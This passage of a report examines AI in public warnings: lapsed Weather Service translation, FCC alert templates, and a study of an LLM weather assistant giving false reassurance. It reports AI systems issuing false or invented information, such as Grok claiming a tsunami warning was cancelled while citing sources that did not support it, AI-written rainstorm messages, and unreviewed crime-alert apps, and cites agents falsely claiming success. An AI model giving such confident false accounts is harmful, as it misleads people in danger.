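On 1 April 2025 the Weather Service announced that it had paused its automated translations "until further notice" because its contract with Lilt had lapsed. Eos' *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice* (2025) reports that the agency announced the contract's reinstatement on 24 April and expected service to return by the end of 28 April, almost four weeks after it announced the pause.

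MeriTalk attributes the delay to a new rule requiring department-level review of every contract over $100,000 at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Weather Service's parent agency. The software hadn't failed, but for someone who relied on the Chinese or Samoan text, the effect was the same as a missed warning.

The Weather Service had no ready replacement. NewsNation's *National Weather Service to resume translating its products for non-English speakers* reports that it had moved to AI because manual translation was labour-intensive and not sustainable. According to an internal memo seen by Grist, offices in the southern region, home to 77 million people, had stopped radio translations and would not go back to the earlier method. An employee told Grist that the reason was the extra workload, at a time when the agency was losing staff. Neither Grist nor Eos identifies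 anyone harmed during the lapse. But an agency that automates translation can lose the ability to do it by hand, and may discover this only when the supplier's service stops.

### What the Government Accountability Office found

In its January 2026 review, GAO said the AI project could play a key role in making weather information accessible, but criticised how the Weather Service was managing it.

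The Weather Service allocated about $2.7 million to the project over fiscal years 2022 to 2025. The revised contract cut annual funding from about $1 million to $600,000, ruled out work on new languages before April 2026 and left little room to improve the existing models. The agency asked Congress for no money for the project in fiscal 2026 because it was waiting for guidance on a presidential order that made English the country's official language. But it stated in its budget documents that it would keep translating key products into the same five languages.

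The Weather Service had a plan for expanding translation but had not set measurable performance goals, worked out what resources it needed or updated the plan for the longer term. Officials said they didn't know how the project would fit with other work, such as a new website. Without a target for accuracy, nobody can judge whether the current level of error is acceptable or when translation into a language is good enough to launch.

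Officials and outside groups also told GAO that translations needed human review to ensure accuracy. This is hard to do when the service takes one minute and exists because the agency lacks bilingual staff. A workable compromise would be to review a sample every week, taking more from the languages with the least training data.

GAO's only recommendation was that the Weather Service write an updated plan with measurable goals and deadlines, the resources needed for each goal, and ways to deal with obstacles. The agency agreed. In late April 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, which means GAO had not yet confirmed any action.

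The review also found that between December 2019 and December 2024, state and local authorities sent most of their phone alerts, which may contain evacuation orders, in English only. The AI project doesn't address this larger gap.

### The FCC's templates for phone alerts

The FCC decided in 2023 that phone alerts in languages other than English would use templates. In January 2025 it issued templates for 18 types of alert, including tornado, flash flood, fire, tsunami and earthquake alerts, in 13 languages plus English and American Sign Language. RBR's *Multilingual Wireless Emergency Alerts OK’d* lists the 13 languages as Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Haitian Creole, Hindi, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Tagalog and Vietnamese.

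An official chooses the type of alert and fills in its details. The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2025) provides for four blanks for these details. Each phone then displays the alert in the language it is set to, above the English version. If that language has no template, the phone shows only English. A Somali speaker would therefore get only English, as would a Korean speaker who had left the phone set to English.

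The sign-language templates are videos with no blanks for details such as the place and time. A deaf person who signs can learn from the video that there is a tornado warning, but has to read those details in the English text below it.

Some commenters on the plan wanted machine translation instead. Slator's *Over a Dozen Attorneys General Call on FCC* reports two reasons the FCC refused. The full Commission had already rejected machine translation in 2023, and the bureau that wrote the 2025 order had no authority to reverse that decision. The order also cited concerns about accuracy and the risk to people who receive a mistranslated alert. Neither reason rested on a test of the Weather Service's system.

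Templates have had supply problems too. The carriers' deadline depended on publication of the January 2025 order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the order did not appear there until December. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Sets Compliance Deadline* (2026) gives carriers until 12 June 2028 to comply, more than four and a half years after the Commission adopted the policy. Even then, the requirement will apply only to carriers, and officials can still send alerts in English alone. (The section on liability covers the broader alerting order that the FCC adopted in June 2026.)

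### Which errors each method leaves

| | Weather Service's AI translation | FCC templates |
|---|---|---|
| Languages besides English | Five | 13, plus American Sign Language |
| What it can express | Whole forecasts and warnings | 18 types of alert, with four blanks |
| Human check of the wording | None before release for urgent warnings | Before any emergency |
| How people receive it | Mostly by visiting a separate website | Automatically, on their phones |
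| Availability | Since 2023, in some areas | Carriers must support it from June 2028 |

The main strength of templates is that people can check and correct all of them before anyone is in danger. Eighteen alerts in 13 languages make 234 short texts, few enough for several native speakers to read each one.

The remaining risk is mostly in the blanks. Suppose that an official fills in each of the four correctly 99% of the time, the rate assumed earlier for machine translation, and again treat errors as independent:

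chance that all four are right = 0.99^4 = 0.96

The official fills them in once, so this figure is the same for one language or thirteen. For a machine translating ten facts, the earlier sum gave 61% with five languages. With 13 it falls much further:

chance that all 130 are right = 0.99^130 = 0.27

Shared errors would raise the figure for machine translation, but that figure also excludes any mistakes in the English original. The comparison shows why templates do better as the number of languages grows.

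If an official types the wrong town into a template's blank, the warning has the wrong town in every language. The official's colleagues can see the mistake, though, because it is also in the English version. A machine translation error in the Vietnamese version alone could go unnoticed until a Vietnamese reader complained. An official might also enter a description such as "low-lying areas by the river" instead of a place name, and those words would presumably stay in English in the middle of a Korean sentence.

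Templates also can't cover situations nobody foresaw. The FCC declined to adopt general templates for evacuation and for sheltering in place. San Juan County could have used a flash flood template in October 2026, but no template would have included the order to leave Rancho de Animas and Pryor Lane, or the news that McGee Park was open. A language model can translate all of that at once, and can translate an update an hour later if one of the roads closes.

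A family's experience in Mayfield, Kentucky, suggests that even a short, standard text can help get people to safety. Grist reports that the family, Guatemalan immigrants who spoke only Spanish, did not understand an English tornado alert on their phones in December 2021. When a second alert came in Spanish, they ran downstairs. Ten minutes later the tornado destroyed the floor they had left. The Spanish alert probably came from a template, because the Weather Service writes its Spanish alerts that way.

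It makes sense to use templates for the first alert, when seconds count and the message is simple, and machine translation for the longer updates that follow. The translation system could store the approved wording for hazards and protective actions, so that the model would generate only the new parts. Lilt's system already does this with sentences that forecasters have reviewed. Local evacuation orders are the hardest case because they are both urgent and specific, and neither programme now covers them well.

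### Live translation without review

The clearest weather example of unreviewed translation comes from Facebook. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center posted its key messages in Spanish, using the correct term for storm surge, "marejada ciclónica". Facebook automatically translated the post for English-speaking users, and one of its translations of the term was "cyclonic dizziness". Some commenters were alarmed and others amused.

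Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues suspect that Facebook's translator had no training in weather terms. They use the case to argue for specialised systems such as their own, but the facts don't depend on that argument. The Hurricane Center had published a correct text, and a company it didn't control changed the meaning before it reached readers. English speakers could at least find the original warnings in English, but a Spanish speaker reading an automatic translation of an English post might have had nothing to compare it with.

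Broadcasters face a harder problem, because they translate live speech and the subtitles appear within seconds. In February 2025 NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, ended an AI subtitle service on its international online stream after the Chinese subtitles gave the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, their Chinese name. In April 2026 KBS, South Korea's public broadcaster, put out an error in live machine-translated subtitles that nobody had reviewed. Neither case involved a disaster warning, and two incidents can't show how often live translation fails.

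The NHK error shows that editors see a live error no sooner than the audience does. NHK could shut the service down only after viewers had read the wrong name. The error was in a place name, which would be one of the most important words in a flood or tsunami warning. A list of required names might well have prevented it, since the islands have been in dispute for decades and any Japanese editor would have listed them. Such a list would help less with a village that had never been in the news before a river flooded it.

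For earthquakes and tsunamis, a broadcaster could write subtitles in advance telling viewers how to protect themselves, and switch to them when an official warning arrives. Machine translation could then handle the studio discussion, where a wrong word is less likely to send someone towards the water.

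## Chatbots, search summaries and apps that contradict or invent warnings

Facebook mistranslated the Hurricane Center's term for storm surge as "cyclonic dizziness", but the Center's own post was still correct. Chatbots, AI search summaries and alert apps can also change a correct warning after its release, even when they aren't translating it. Some also publish alerts about dangers that no alerting authority has warned of.

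### How a correct warning goes wrong after release

After issuing a warning, an authority may raise or lower its level, and eventually cancels the warning or lets it expire. An app that checks the official feed every minute and copies the text will rarely be far out of date. A chatbot or search summary composes a new answer each time, and whether that answer is current depends on the source material it uses.

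That material is often a web page. A news story that was right at noon may be wrong by one o'clock, and a search engine may still hold the noon copy. An answer that draws on several pages can also mix up two events, or two places in the same event. Such mistakes are easy to make when a tsunami crosses an ocean, because agencies in several countries issue and cancel warnings for different coasts at different times.

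Some assistants have no access to live alerts. For example, a voice assistant might pass its model only the user's question, the temperature and the wind speed. If a flood warning is in force, nothing in those inputs indicates that it has been left out, so the model may describe a mild afternoon without mentioning the warning.

A service can also mistake one kind of official message for another. The Common Alerting Protocol has a status field that separates actual alerts from tests and exercises. Software that ignores this field can publish a monthly test as an emergency.

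### Two tsunami warnings

On 29 July 2025, Hawaii time, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Pacific coast. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, a reprinted SFGate report, describes what followed in Hawaii. Authorities issued a tsunami warning at 2:43 p.m. That evening Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, told a user that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe," the reply read.

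The center had not cancelled its warning. The waves reached the islands only that evening, and the center did not lower the warning to an advisory until after 10:30 p.m. Grok repeated the error to other users and cited sources that did not support it. Yet four minutes after the reply about 3:23, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and the warning was active.

Grok writes each reply separately, so two people asking at nearly the same moment can get answers based on different posts and pages. It may also have picked up a cancellation for another coast, but xAI has not explained what happened. The false reply was persuasive because, like a good official notice, it named the responsible agency, gave an exact time and offered a reason. Anyone who had driven uphill at three o'clock could reasonably have gone home after reading it.

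X did not answer SFGate's request for comment. Grok replied to one complaint with "We'll improve accuracy", but the chatbot generated that reply too, and it doesn't commit the company to anything.

Users also reported that Google's AI overviews, the generated summaries that often appear above search results, gave wrong information about the warnings. One critic called a summary "dangerously wrong" but had added "+ai" to the search to make it appear, so this example doesn't show what most people saw. Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said that Search updates quickly and automatically, and that it now showed a dedicated alert feature to people searching about the tsunami. Two months earlier, Google had said it set "an even higher bar" for showing support from reliable sources in high-stakes searches. The reporter's searches the next morning brought up a small advisory symbol, then only news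 stories once the advisory for the San Francisco Bay Area had ended. The tsunami caused no major damage.

The tsunami off Aomori in northern Japan on 8 December 2025 gives some idea of how quickly Google Search would have to update. Google's AI summary reportedly gave users false reassurance while the tsunami warning was in force. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2025) lists the official times for the warning and the time the first wave reached the port of Kuji.

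| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:15 | A magnitude 7.5 earthquake |
| 23:17 | Tsunami advisory for the coast from Hokkaido to Iwate |
| 23:23 | The agency raises the advisory to a warning |
| 23:39 | The first wave reaches Kuji |
| 02:45 | The agency lowers the warning to an advisory |
| 06:20 | The agency lifts the advisory |

An out-of-date page may have caused the error. A summary based on a page saved at 23:20 would have mentioned only an advisory. When the first wave reached Kuji, a page saved 25 minutes earlier would have predated the earthquake. Updating pages every half hour, though fast enough for most searches, is too slow for tsunami warnings.

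Old pages are most dangerous at the start of an event, when they fail to show the danger. After 02:45 an old page would have overstated the danger, which might have kept people away from home a little longer than necessary. The waves in December were small, 64 centimetres at Kuji, but nobody could have known that when the agency issued the warning.

### A replay of real alerts

Two incidents can't show how often an assistant contradicts a real warning, which Fadurudeen (2026) tried to measure in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*. Fadurudeen, an independent researcher, built Stormwise, an open-source tool that gives voice assistants advice on preparing for severe weather. During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, Fadurudeen compared the tool with a version that received only the season and current conditions. That version answered that there were no active alerts, although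 the National Weather Service had issued two.

To find out how common such answers are, Fadurudeen needed real alerts that the model could face again and again. A program checked the official feed for 61 US cities every ten minutes between 19 and 23 October 2026 and saved what it found, along with regular records of the weather. It also recorded the weather in six foreign cities. From these records Fadurudeen built 117 cases:

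- 69 US cases with at least one active alert
- 32 US cases with none
- 16 cases in foreign cities, which the US service doesn't cover.

In Stormwise, the model must fill in a form with the main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", a list of steps to take and its reasoning. In normal use it receives the basic facts of each alert, such as its name, area and headline, but not the full text or the official instructions. It also receives a detailed set of standing instructions, called the production prompt. One sentence in that prompt is an instruction that, if there are no active alerts, the model should say so plainly and briefly and not invent urgency.

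Fadurudeen ran every case through this full system and four altered versions, which varied the model's instructions and whether it saw the alerts. The neutral prompt leaves out the sentence about quiet days. Its form also leaves out the example phrase "no active alerts right now", which might have led the model to say there were no alerts. All five versions used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a temperature of 0.

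| Version | Sees alerts | Instructions | False reassurance | Quiet cases rated above "none" | Quiet cases rated "moderate" or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Production prompt | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts only | Yes | Neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Blind | No | Neutral prompt | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Blind with disclosure | No | Neutral prompt, plus an order to say that it can't see live alerts and to point to official sources | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
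| Bare question | No | None | 0 of 69 | No rating | No rating |

The zero for the bare question means little, because all 69 answers were just questions about what the user was preparing for. The full system has 66 answers instead of 69 because three calls failed.

#### What happened without alerts

Without alerts, 26 of the 69 answers (38%) described calm conditions or no immediate threat to someone who was under an official alert. None stated outright that there was no alert, so the exact error from Tucson did not recur. Another 19 answers dealt with a different hazard and seven understated the danger, leaving 17 that suited the situation.

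Many of the reassuring answers may have been right about the weather at that moment. The model had data on current conditions, but alerts are often about the next few hours, and a clear sky is poor evidence about whether there will be a flood three hours later.

Because every version faced the same cases, Fadurudeen could compare them pair by pair with McNemar's test. Let b be the number of cases in which only the first version gave false reassurance, and c the number in which only the second did. Then

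χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the two versions were equally prone to the error, χ² would exceed 3.84 by chance about one time in twenty. For the blind version against the one with alerts, b is 26 and c is 0, so χ² is 24. Giving the model the alerts clearly made it less prone to the error.

Comparing the blind version with the one that included the instruction to disclose gives b = 9, c = 14 and χ² = 0.7. The instruction did not measurably help, and the rise from 26 to 31 could be due to chance. Only 12 of the 69 answers were classed as disclosing the gap. That class included any answer that both disclosed the gap and reassured the user, so 31 may undercount the reassuring answers.

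This result is discouraging for developers, because adding a sentence to a prompt is much easier than connecting a live feed. It also conflicts with an earlier experiment that Fadurudeen cites, in which an instruction to be open about failures cut an AI agent's false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. The instruction may have had less effect on Stormwise models without alerts because they received no error message, whereas the agent's tools in the earlier experiment had visibly failed.

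#### What happened on quiet days

With the neutral prompt, even the version of the assistant that could see alerts raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases that had none, though it rated nearly all of these "minor" and only one "moderate". The versions that could not see alerts rated almost half of the cases without one "moderate". A user of those versions could therefore be told that all was calm during a flood alert, and get a worrying answer when there was no alert.

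In a follow-up that Fadurudeen registered in advance, adding the production prompt's sentence about quiet days to the sparse neutral prompt cut the alarms from 28 of 32 to 10. Removing that sentence from the production prompt raised them only from none to one, so something else in the production prompt also prevents alarms. Fadurudeen has not identified it.

#### How far to trust the zeros

When a test of n answers finds no errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that the study uses is

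3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For 66 answers this is 5.5%, so the results are still compatible with 5,500 false reassurances if 100,000 people asked such an assistant about a storm.

In a pilot study of 16 cases, the disclosure order produced no false reassurance, which misleadingly made it look like a complete fix. Fadurudeen blames the small sample, for which the formula gives an upper limit of 19% on the rate of false reassurance. But if the true rate was 45%, the chance of seeing none in 16 cases would be about 1 in 14,000, so the pilot's scoring or choice of cases was probably at fault too.

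Scoring the answers accurately is a serious problem. Fadurudeen first searched them automatically for telltale phrases and found only 4 of the 57 false reassurances that hand labelling later identified. The search results also suggested that the disclosure order had cut the rate from 21.7% to 5.8%. A company that tests its assistant by searching for "no active alerts" could gain the same false confidence.

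Hand labelling has its own weakness, since Fadurudeen was the only rater and had built the system under test. The labelling hid which version had produced each answer, but an answer that cites a specific warning reveals the version. Fadurudeen at first marked six of the full system's 66 answers (9.1%) as false reassurance. After rereading them, Fadurudeen wrote more detailed categories, and the figure fell to zero. The change is defensible because none of the six had denied the alert, and Fadurudeen reports it openly. But three of the full system's answers still played an alert down, and four dealt with the wrong hazard. A second rater might have counted some of these seven as false reassurance.

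The cases were also fairly mild. Only nine involved "severe" alerts, and none involved the weather service's highest category, "extreme". The computer that collected the alerts was in sleep mode for 77% of the period, so it probably missed short-lived ones such as tornado warnings. The study covers one model in one tool, and the 38% applies best to an assistant that has weather data but no alerts. It is not an estimate of how often consumer chatbots fail, because many of them can search the web.

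The three failed calls were all real alert cases, and the users would have received nothing. When Fadurudeen reran the calls, they worked but used almost the whole length allowed for an answer. Complicated situations need longer answers. A tight length limit can therefore leave people without an answer when several alerts are in force at once, though raising the limit takes one line of code.

Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked". Which message is correct depends on whether the software around the model contacted the official feed. That software could therefore print the message by a fixed rule, along with the official headline, and leave only the advice to the model.

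### Test messages shown as real

Stormwise also had a kind of fault much older than language models. The program that fetches the alerts did not check their status, so it could have presented a test message to a user as a real warning. All ten tsunami cases in an early version of the case set were test messages from the weather service. Fadurudeen found this out only because the model recognised one of them as a test.

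Weather apps made the same kind of mistake on 6 February 2018, without any generative AI. At about 8:30 a.m. the National Tsunami Warning Center sent a routine monthly test. AccuWeather, a private forecasting company, pushed it to phones along the US East Coast, the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean as a tsunami warning. According to the Daily Hampshire Gazette (2018), the company's computers scan the codes in such warnings and pass them on without human input. The Weather Channel's app showed the warning too.

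The message's header contained the word "TEST". A person would have noticed the word, and people who opened the notification did notice it. WHYY's *False alarms highlight weaknesses in national alert system* (2018) reports that one man's co-workers in Connecticut asked whether they should evacuate.

The weather service and AccuWeather blamed each other. The weather service said an investigation had confirmed that the message was coded as a test, and Newsday (2018) cites a Washington Post check that found the letter T, for test, at the start of the code in every message. AccuWeather told NPR (2018) that the machine-readable codes had marked the message as a real warning. Daryl Herzmann, an analyst at Iowa State University who archives weather service data, offered an explanation that fits both accounts. He said the message was coded as a test, but the service had reused a tracking number from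 an earlier tsunami warning, which probably confused AccuWeather's software. Four months later, a weather service spokeswoman acknowledged in Claims Journal (2018) that a reused number had led a vendor to treat a test as real in one of that year's false alarms.

AccuWeather (2018) later said that the codes conflicted and that its system had therefore treated the warning as real, because people might have only minutes to escape. The rule for earthquake alerts can be used to judge that choice. Suppose this coast has 240 tests, one a month for twenty years, for every real tsunami warning, and the codes are equally likely to conflict in tests and in real warnings. A message with conflicting codes then has a 1 in 241 chance of being real, so publishing it makes sense only if a missed warning does more than 240 times as much harm as a false alarm.

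That isn't absurd for a tsunami, but a real warning would hardly ever have "TEST" in its header, so the true chance was far lower. AccuWeather's software gave that word too little weight. The company had known of the weakness for years. It had complained to the weather service after a similar incident in 2014, and called the method of marking tests "less than perfect".

On 11 May 2018, television and radio stations in Alaska broadcast another tsunami test as real. The weather service first said that the message had lost its test code when it was retransmitted in a shortened form. It later withdrew that explanation and said that a vendor's server had failed to recognise the test. Claims Journal also reports the service as saying that thousands of vendor systems decode these tests correctly every month.

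Herzmann told AccuWeather that automated processes may ignore the word "Test" and rely on other parts of the message. A language model does read the word, and one caught the error in Stormwise that way, but Fadurudeen rightly says this should not be relied on as a safeguard. A simple fixed rule can discard every message whose status is not "Actual", and Fadurudeen now applies one when building the case set.

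### AI-written rainstorm messages in China

The services discussed so far started from an official message, but a company in China published its own rainstorm warnings. Wang's (2026) Beijing News report, *乱发AI生成的暴雨预警，一平台被查处*, describes a public service platform that texted city residents about an extreme rainstorm. The texts were worded as friendly reminders. Residents reported them to the meteorological authorities, who investigated.

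Inspectors found that the platform had never checked with the local weather service. Its AI had collected scattered information from the internet, written the messages and sent them automatically. The China Meteorological Administration, which publicised the case on 20 July 2026, said the messages differed greatly from the official forecast and had no scientific basis.

The authorities summoned the person who ran the platform. They ordered the platform to stop issuing weather information, delete what it had published, explain the violation and correct it by a deadline. Wang reports no fine. Chinese law reserves public forecasts and severe weather warnings for official stations, so the messages would have been illegal even if accurate.

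This is one of the clearest cases of generative AI producing a false public alarm, because the authority attributes the messages to AI. But the account comes entirely from that authority, which holds the monopoly on warnings. It omits the platform's name, the text of the messages, the number of people who received them and any response from the company.

The same announcement criticised bloggers who had used AI weather models to publish their own forecasts of the path and rainfall of Typhoon Bavi. Such models calculate forecasts from atmospheric data, and the results may be quite good, whereas the platform's system only rewrote fragments of other people's text.

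### Training exercises that became emergencies

Several apps in the United States turn emergency radio traffic into alerts. One of them, CrimeRadar, transcribes police and fire dispatch audio, summarises it with a generative model, maps the incident and notifies users. No official approves these alerts. Dispatchers and crews use the radio to pass on first reports, which are often incomplete, and not to warn the public.

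On 30 January 2026 some people around Frederick, Colorado, received a notification that firefighters were battling a "commercial blaze" downtown. The local fire district said an app had misinterpreted a training exercise simulating a fire there. Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026) adds that the district's spokesperson did not know how the app got access to the channel.

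In Waco, Texas, an app reported that a shooting had injured a police officer. This too was a training exercise. A police spokesperson told KXXV, a local television station, that the app had merged traffic from a back channel with the main channel.

In December 2025, CrimeRadar falsely reported that someone had shot a 17-year-old in downtown Columbia, Missouri, at 7:13 a.m. According to ABC 17 News' *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report*, police said the app had transcribed radio traffic from other jurisdictions, including Randolph, Jackson and Perry counties. The alert also referred to "Genevieve County", but the Missouri county is called Ste. Genevieve (KBIA, 2025).

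These and other cases went wrong at different points between the radio and the phone.

| Place | What was really going on | What the app reported | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick, Colorado | A fire training exercise | A fire downtown | Missed context |
| Waco, Texas | A police training exercise | An officer injured in a shooting | Merged channels |
| Columbia, Missouri | Radio traffic from other counties | A teenager shot downtown | Merged places |
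| Bend, Oregon | A charity event, "Shop with a Cop" | "Shot with the cop" | Misheard words |
| Orange, Massachusetts | A call that named a person at Town Hall | "Shooter at Town Hall" | Misheard name |
| Longmont, Colorado | No report of an apartment fire | An apartment fire, though the audio gave no location | Unsupported location |
| Boulder, Colorado | An old post online | An active shooter at a federal building | Out-of-date source |

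The last alert came from Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network that uses an AI service called Samdesk, and led several people to call Boulder's dispatchers. The Athol Daily News reported the Bend and Orange cases. Laura Haas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the newspaper that radio speech is hard for these systems because there is much less recorded speech than text to train on, and even less from emergency radio. Codes and muddled audio make radio speech harder still to interpret. The recording from Bend is murky, but a person can make out "Shop with a Cop".

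Citizen, another crime-alert app, turned "motor vehicle accident" into "murder vehicle accident". 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* cites three sources who say such alerts went live without anyone reading them first.

Some mistakes in these apps may not come from AI. CrimeRadar described an incident at a shop in Greenfield, Massachusetts, fairly accurately, but gave the time as 6:32 p.m. instead of 9:32 p.m. The three-hour gap matches the difference between Pacific and Eastern time, so an ordinary time zone conversion error seems more likely than a misheard word.

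No one has published an error rate for any of these apps. Police departments notice the false reports that cause them trouble and have little reason to count the accurate ones. Star ratings are weak evidence of accuracy because most users have no way to check whether a reported fire took place. CrimeRadar has 33,000 reviews in Apple's app store, many with five stars, and its owners say users value the peace of mind.

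#### How the companies responded

CrimeRadar says it verifies addresses automatically, screens posts with additional AI and sends some sensitive incidents to people for review. The company told the Athol Daily News that the Orange report of a "shooter at Town Hall" had not met its criteria for escalating high-stakes incidents. Those criteria are too narrow if they exclude an alleged shooter in a public building.

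The company also relies on a disclaimer that the summary is AI-generated, unofficial and should be checked. According to Fire & Safety Journal Americas, the disclaimer appears above the summary when a user opens an alert. People who read only the notification on a locked phone may never see it. Similarly, AccuWeather's users had to open the tsunami warning to learn that it was a test.

Nextdoor said it regretted the concern its false alerts had caused. It said it had added checks for alerts about mass shootings and wildfires, and had given local agencies access to a map where they can flag errors. The map is a better safeguard than a disclaimer because the agencies know what is happening, but it also gives them another screen to watch during an emergency.

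Police and dispatchers already spend time checking these reports. A dispatcher in Athol saw the false report about neighbouring Orange on social media and told the Athol police chief, who phoned the chief in Orange. The check worked, but it depended on both chiefs being free to talk. Greenfield's dispatch supervisor warned that residents who call to verify an app's report can tie up staff who should be answering emergency calls.

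Frederick's fire district now plans to hold exercises on a channel that doesn't air publicly. That should stop apps from reporting its drills as fires. Real calls will stay on the public channels, though, so apps could still report a fire where crews arrive to find none.

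## What human review and sign-off can catch

Apps that turn radio traffic into alerts notify people without an official's approval, but an alerting authority can require a named person to approve each warning before release. There is usually time for this with floods, fires and storms, but not with earthquakes. How much approval helps depends on what the approver checks the draft against, how often they notice mistakes, and whether the software sends the version they approved.

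### A sign-off procedure

American agencies largely write their own procedures, if they have any, and FEMA can't check their alerts for them. According to *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, FEMA staff have a log of every alert but can't see the local emergency. If a county warned of a severe thunderstorm when it meant a flash flood, only the county would know.

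The steps below draw on the rules Hawaii adopted after its false missile alert, the functions FEMA has asked software suppliers to provide, and Los Angeles County's practice. Maryland's wrong phone number in 2026 shows why contact details need their own step.

1. Compare the draft line by line with the request from the people at the scene. Strike out any fact that the request doesn't contain.
2. Check the place names in the text, then the area on the map. A reader should be able to tell from the text alone whether the warning applies to them.
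3. Check when the danger begins, when the warning expires, and that the text gives the date and time of issue.
4. Check that the protective action matches the decision. "Leave now" and "get ready to leave" are different decisions.
5. Dial every phone number and open every link.
6. Preview the message as a phone will display it, in the long and short versions, next to the map area.
7. Have a second person, who also has the original request, approve or refuse it.
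8. Release it, and compare the message that leaves the software with the one both people approved.
9. Record the request, the draft, any AI prompt, the final message, the times and both names.

Reviewers most need to see the request for the alert, because a draft can be sensible and still wrong. In its reply to a congressional inquiry, Los Angeles County (2025) explains how these requests reach its alert writers. Commanders in the field decide on the protective action. When the county's emergency operations centre is active, the centre's representatives at the command posts relay the details to the unit that writes and sends alerts. A reviewer who has that message can see when the draft names a street or shelter that wasn't in it. Without it, the reviewer has to rely on general knowledge, which won't expose a believable invention.

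Hawaii is the official model for approval by a second person. Its emergency agency now requires two credentialed officers to sign in and validate every alert and every test, according to *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, the FCC's preliminary findings (Wiley, 2018). Los Angeles County used a different arrangement for almost three weeks in January 2025, when California's state warning centre sent its phone alerts. The county chose the area and helped write the message, and the state centre issued it once the county had confirmed all the information.

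Whether officials can preview an alert before sending it depends on their software, and for years FEMA didn't require a preview function. To get onto FEMA's approved list, a supplier only had to show that its product could write and send a correctly formatted message. FEMA wrote to suppliers in 2015 recommending that they let users preview and cancel alerts, and wrote again in 2018 because some had not added these functions. DHS OIG gives three examples. A representative of Pennsylvania's emergency agency said its software didn't let users preview the actual message. Monterey Park in California sent a live message when it meant to send a test, and couldn't cancel it. Georgia meant to warn of a winter storm, but the public received a confusing message about a civil emergency, and Georgia couldn't cancel that either.

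FEMA agreed to add the missing functions to its agreements with alerting authorities. But in May 2025, *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* noted that FEMA had still not fully set up certification for users and suppliers, five years after Congress ordered improvements.

Guidance on generative AI tends to be general. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) tells public bodies to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, which is sound advice but doesn't specify what to check in an evacuation order. The ban that Grist found at most American emergency agencies is simpler, but if staff quietly ignore it, reviewers won't know to look for invented facts. It would be safer to permit the tool and require drafters to mark AI-written text and attach the notes that went into the prompt.

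### The arithmetic of one reviewer

Let e be the share of drafts that contain a serious error, and c the share of those errors that a reviewer catches. Then

share of warnings released with an error = e × (1 − c)

If 5% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, go out wrong. If the reviewer catches only half, 2.5% do. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are wrong to begin with, and either 10 or 25 of those reach the public. (The sum assumes that the agency corrects and sends every draft, and that the corrections are right.)

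The 5% is only an illustration. FEMA told the inspector general's staff that mistakes are infrequent, but it doesn't officially track them. It usually hears of one only when an agency asks for help correcting it.

A better drafting tool could fail to make warnings safer if reviewers catch fewer of its errors. Suppose AI reduces the share of wrong drafts from 5% to 2%, but the reviewer comes to trust the drafts and catches 50% of the errors instead of 80%. By the same formula, the share that goes out wrong is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, the same as before. If the reviewer caught only 20% of the errors, that share would be 1.6%, higher than without the tool.

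An agency can estimate its catch rate by planting errors in practice drafts and counting how many its staff find. The estimate is imprecise if only a few errors are planted. If staff find 16 out of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. These exercises should run on a system that can't reach the public, because Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 was sent during a drill.

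### Why reviewers miss errors

Most local officials get little practice at approving emergency alerts. From April 2012 to January 2018, American authorities sent more than 36,000 alerts through IPAWS, of which 96% were about the weather and 2% about abducted children. That leaves about 720 for everything else, including evacuation orders and chemical spills. In February 2018 there were 1,030 alerting authorities, so they sent an average of fewer than one of these other alerts each in almost six years. The figures are old, and some authorities send far more alerts than others. Los Angeles County sent dozens during the fires of January 2025. But an official approving an evacuation alert in a small county may well be doing it for the first time.

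The official who signs off on a warning is in a hurry. In Hawaii, the false alert went out two minutes after the drill call began. A reviewer under that kind of pressure tends to check only that the text makes sense. This catches garbled sentences but is likely to miss the name of a wrong road, because the sentence still makes sense.

Fluent writing also removes a clue that a warning needs checking. San Juan County's "Breeched banks" looked rushed and might have prompted a colleague to check for other errors. A chatbot's draft is equally polished whether the official typed in careful notes or a guess. The experts Grist interviewed worry most about inexperienced officials rushing out an urgent alert, because they won't know how to evaluate the model's output.

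#### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a well-known experiment in which students did a simplified flying task that involved watching a set of gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The gauges were always right, and the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

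When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded only 59% of the time. Students without an aid, who watched the gauges themselves, responded to 97% of the same events. The aid also sometimes gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65% of the time. Someone reviewing a drafted warning may make the same two kinds of mistake, failing to notice that the draft leaves out a closed road or accepting a shelter that isn't in the request.

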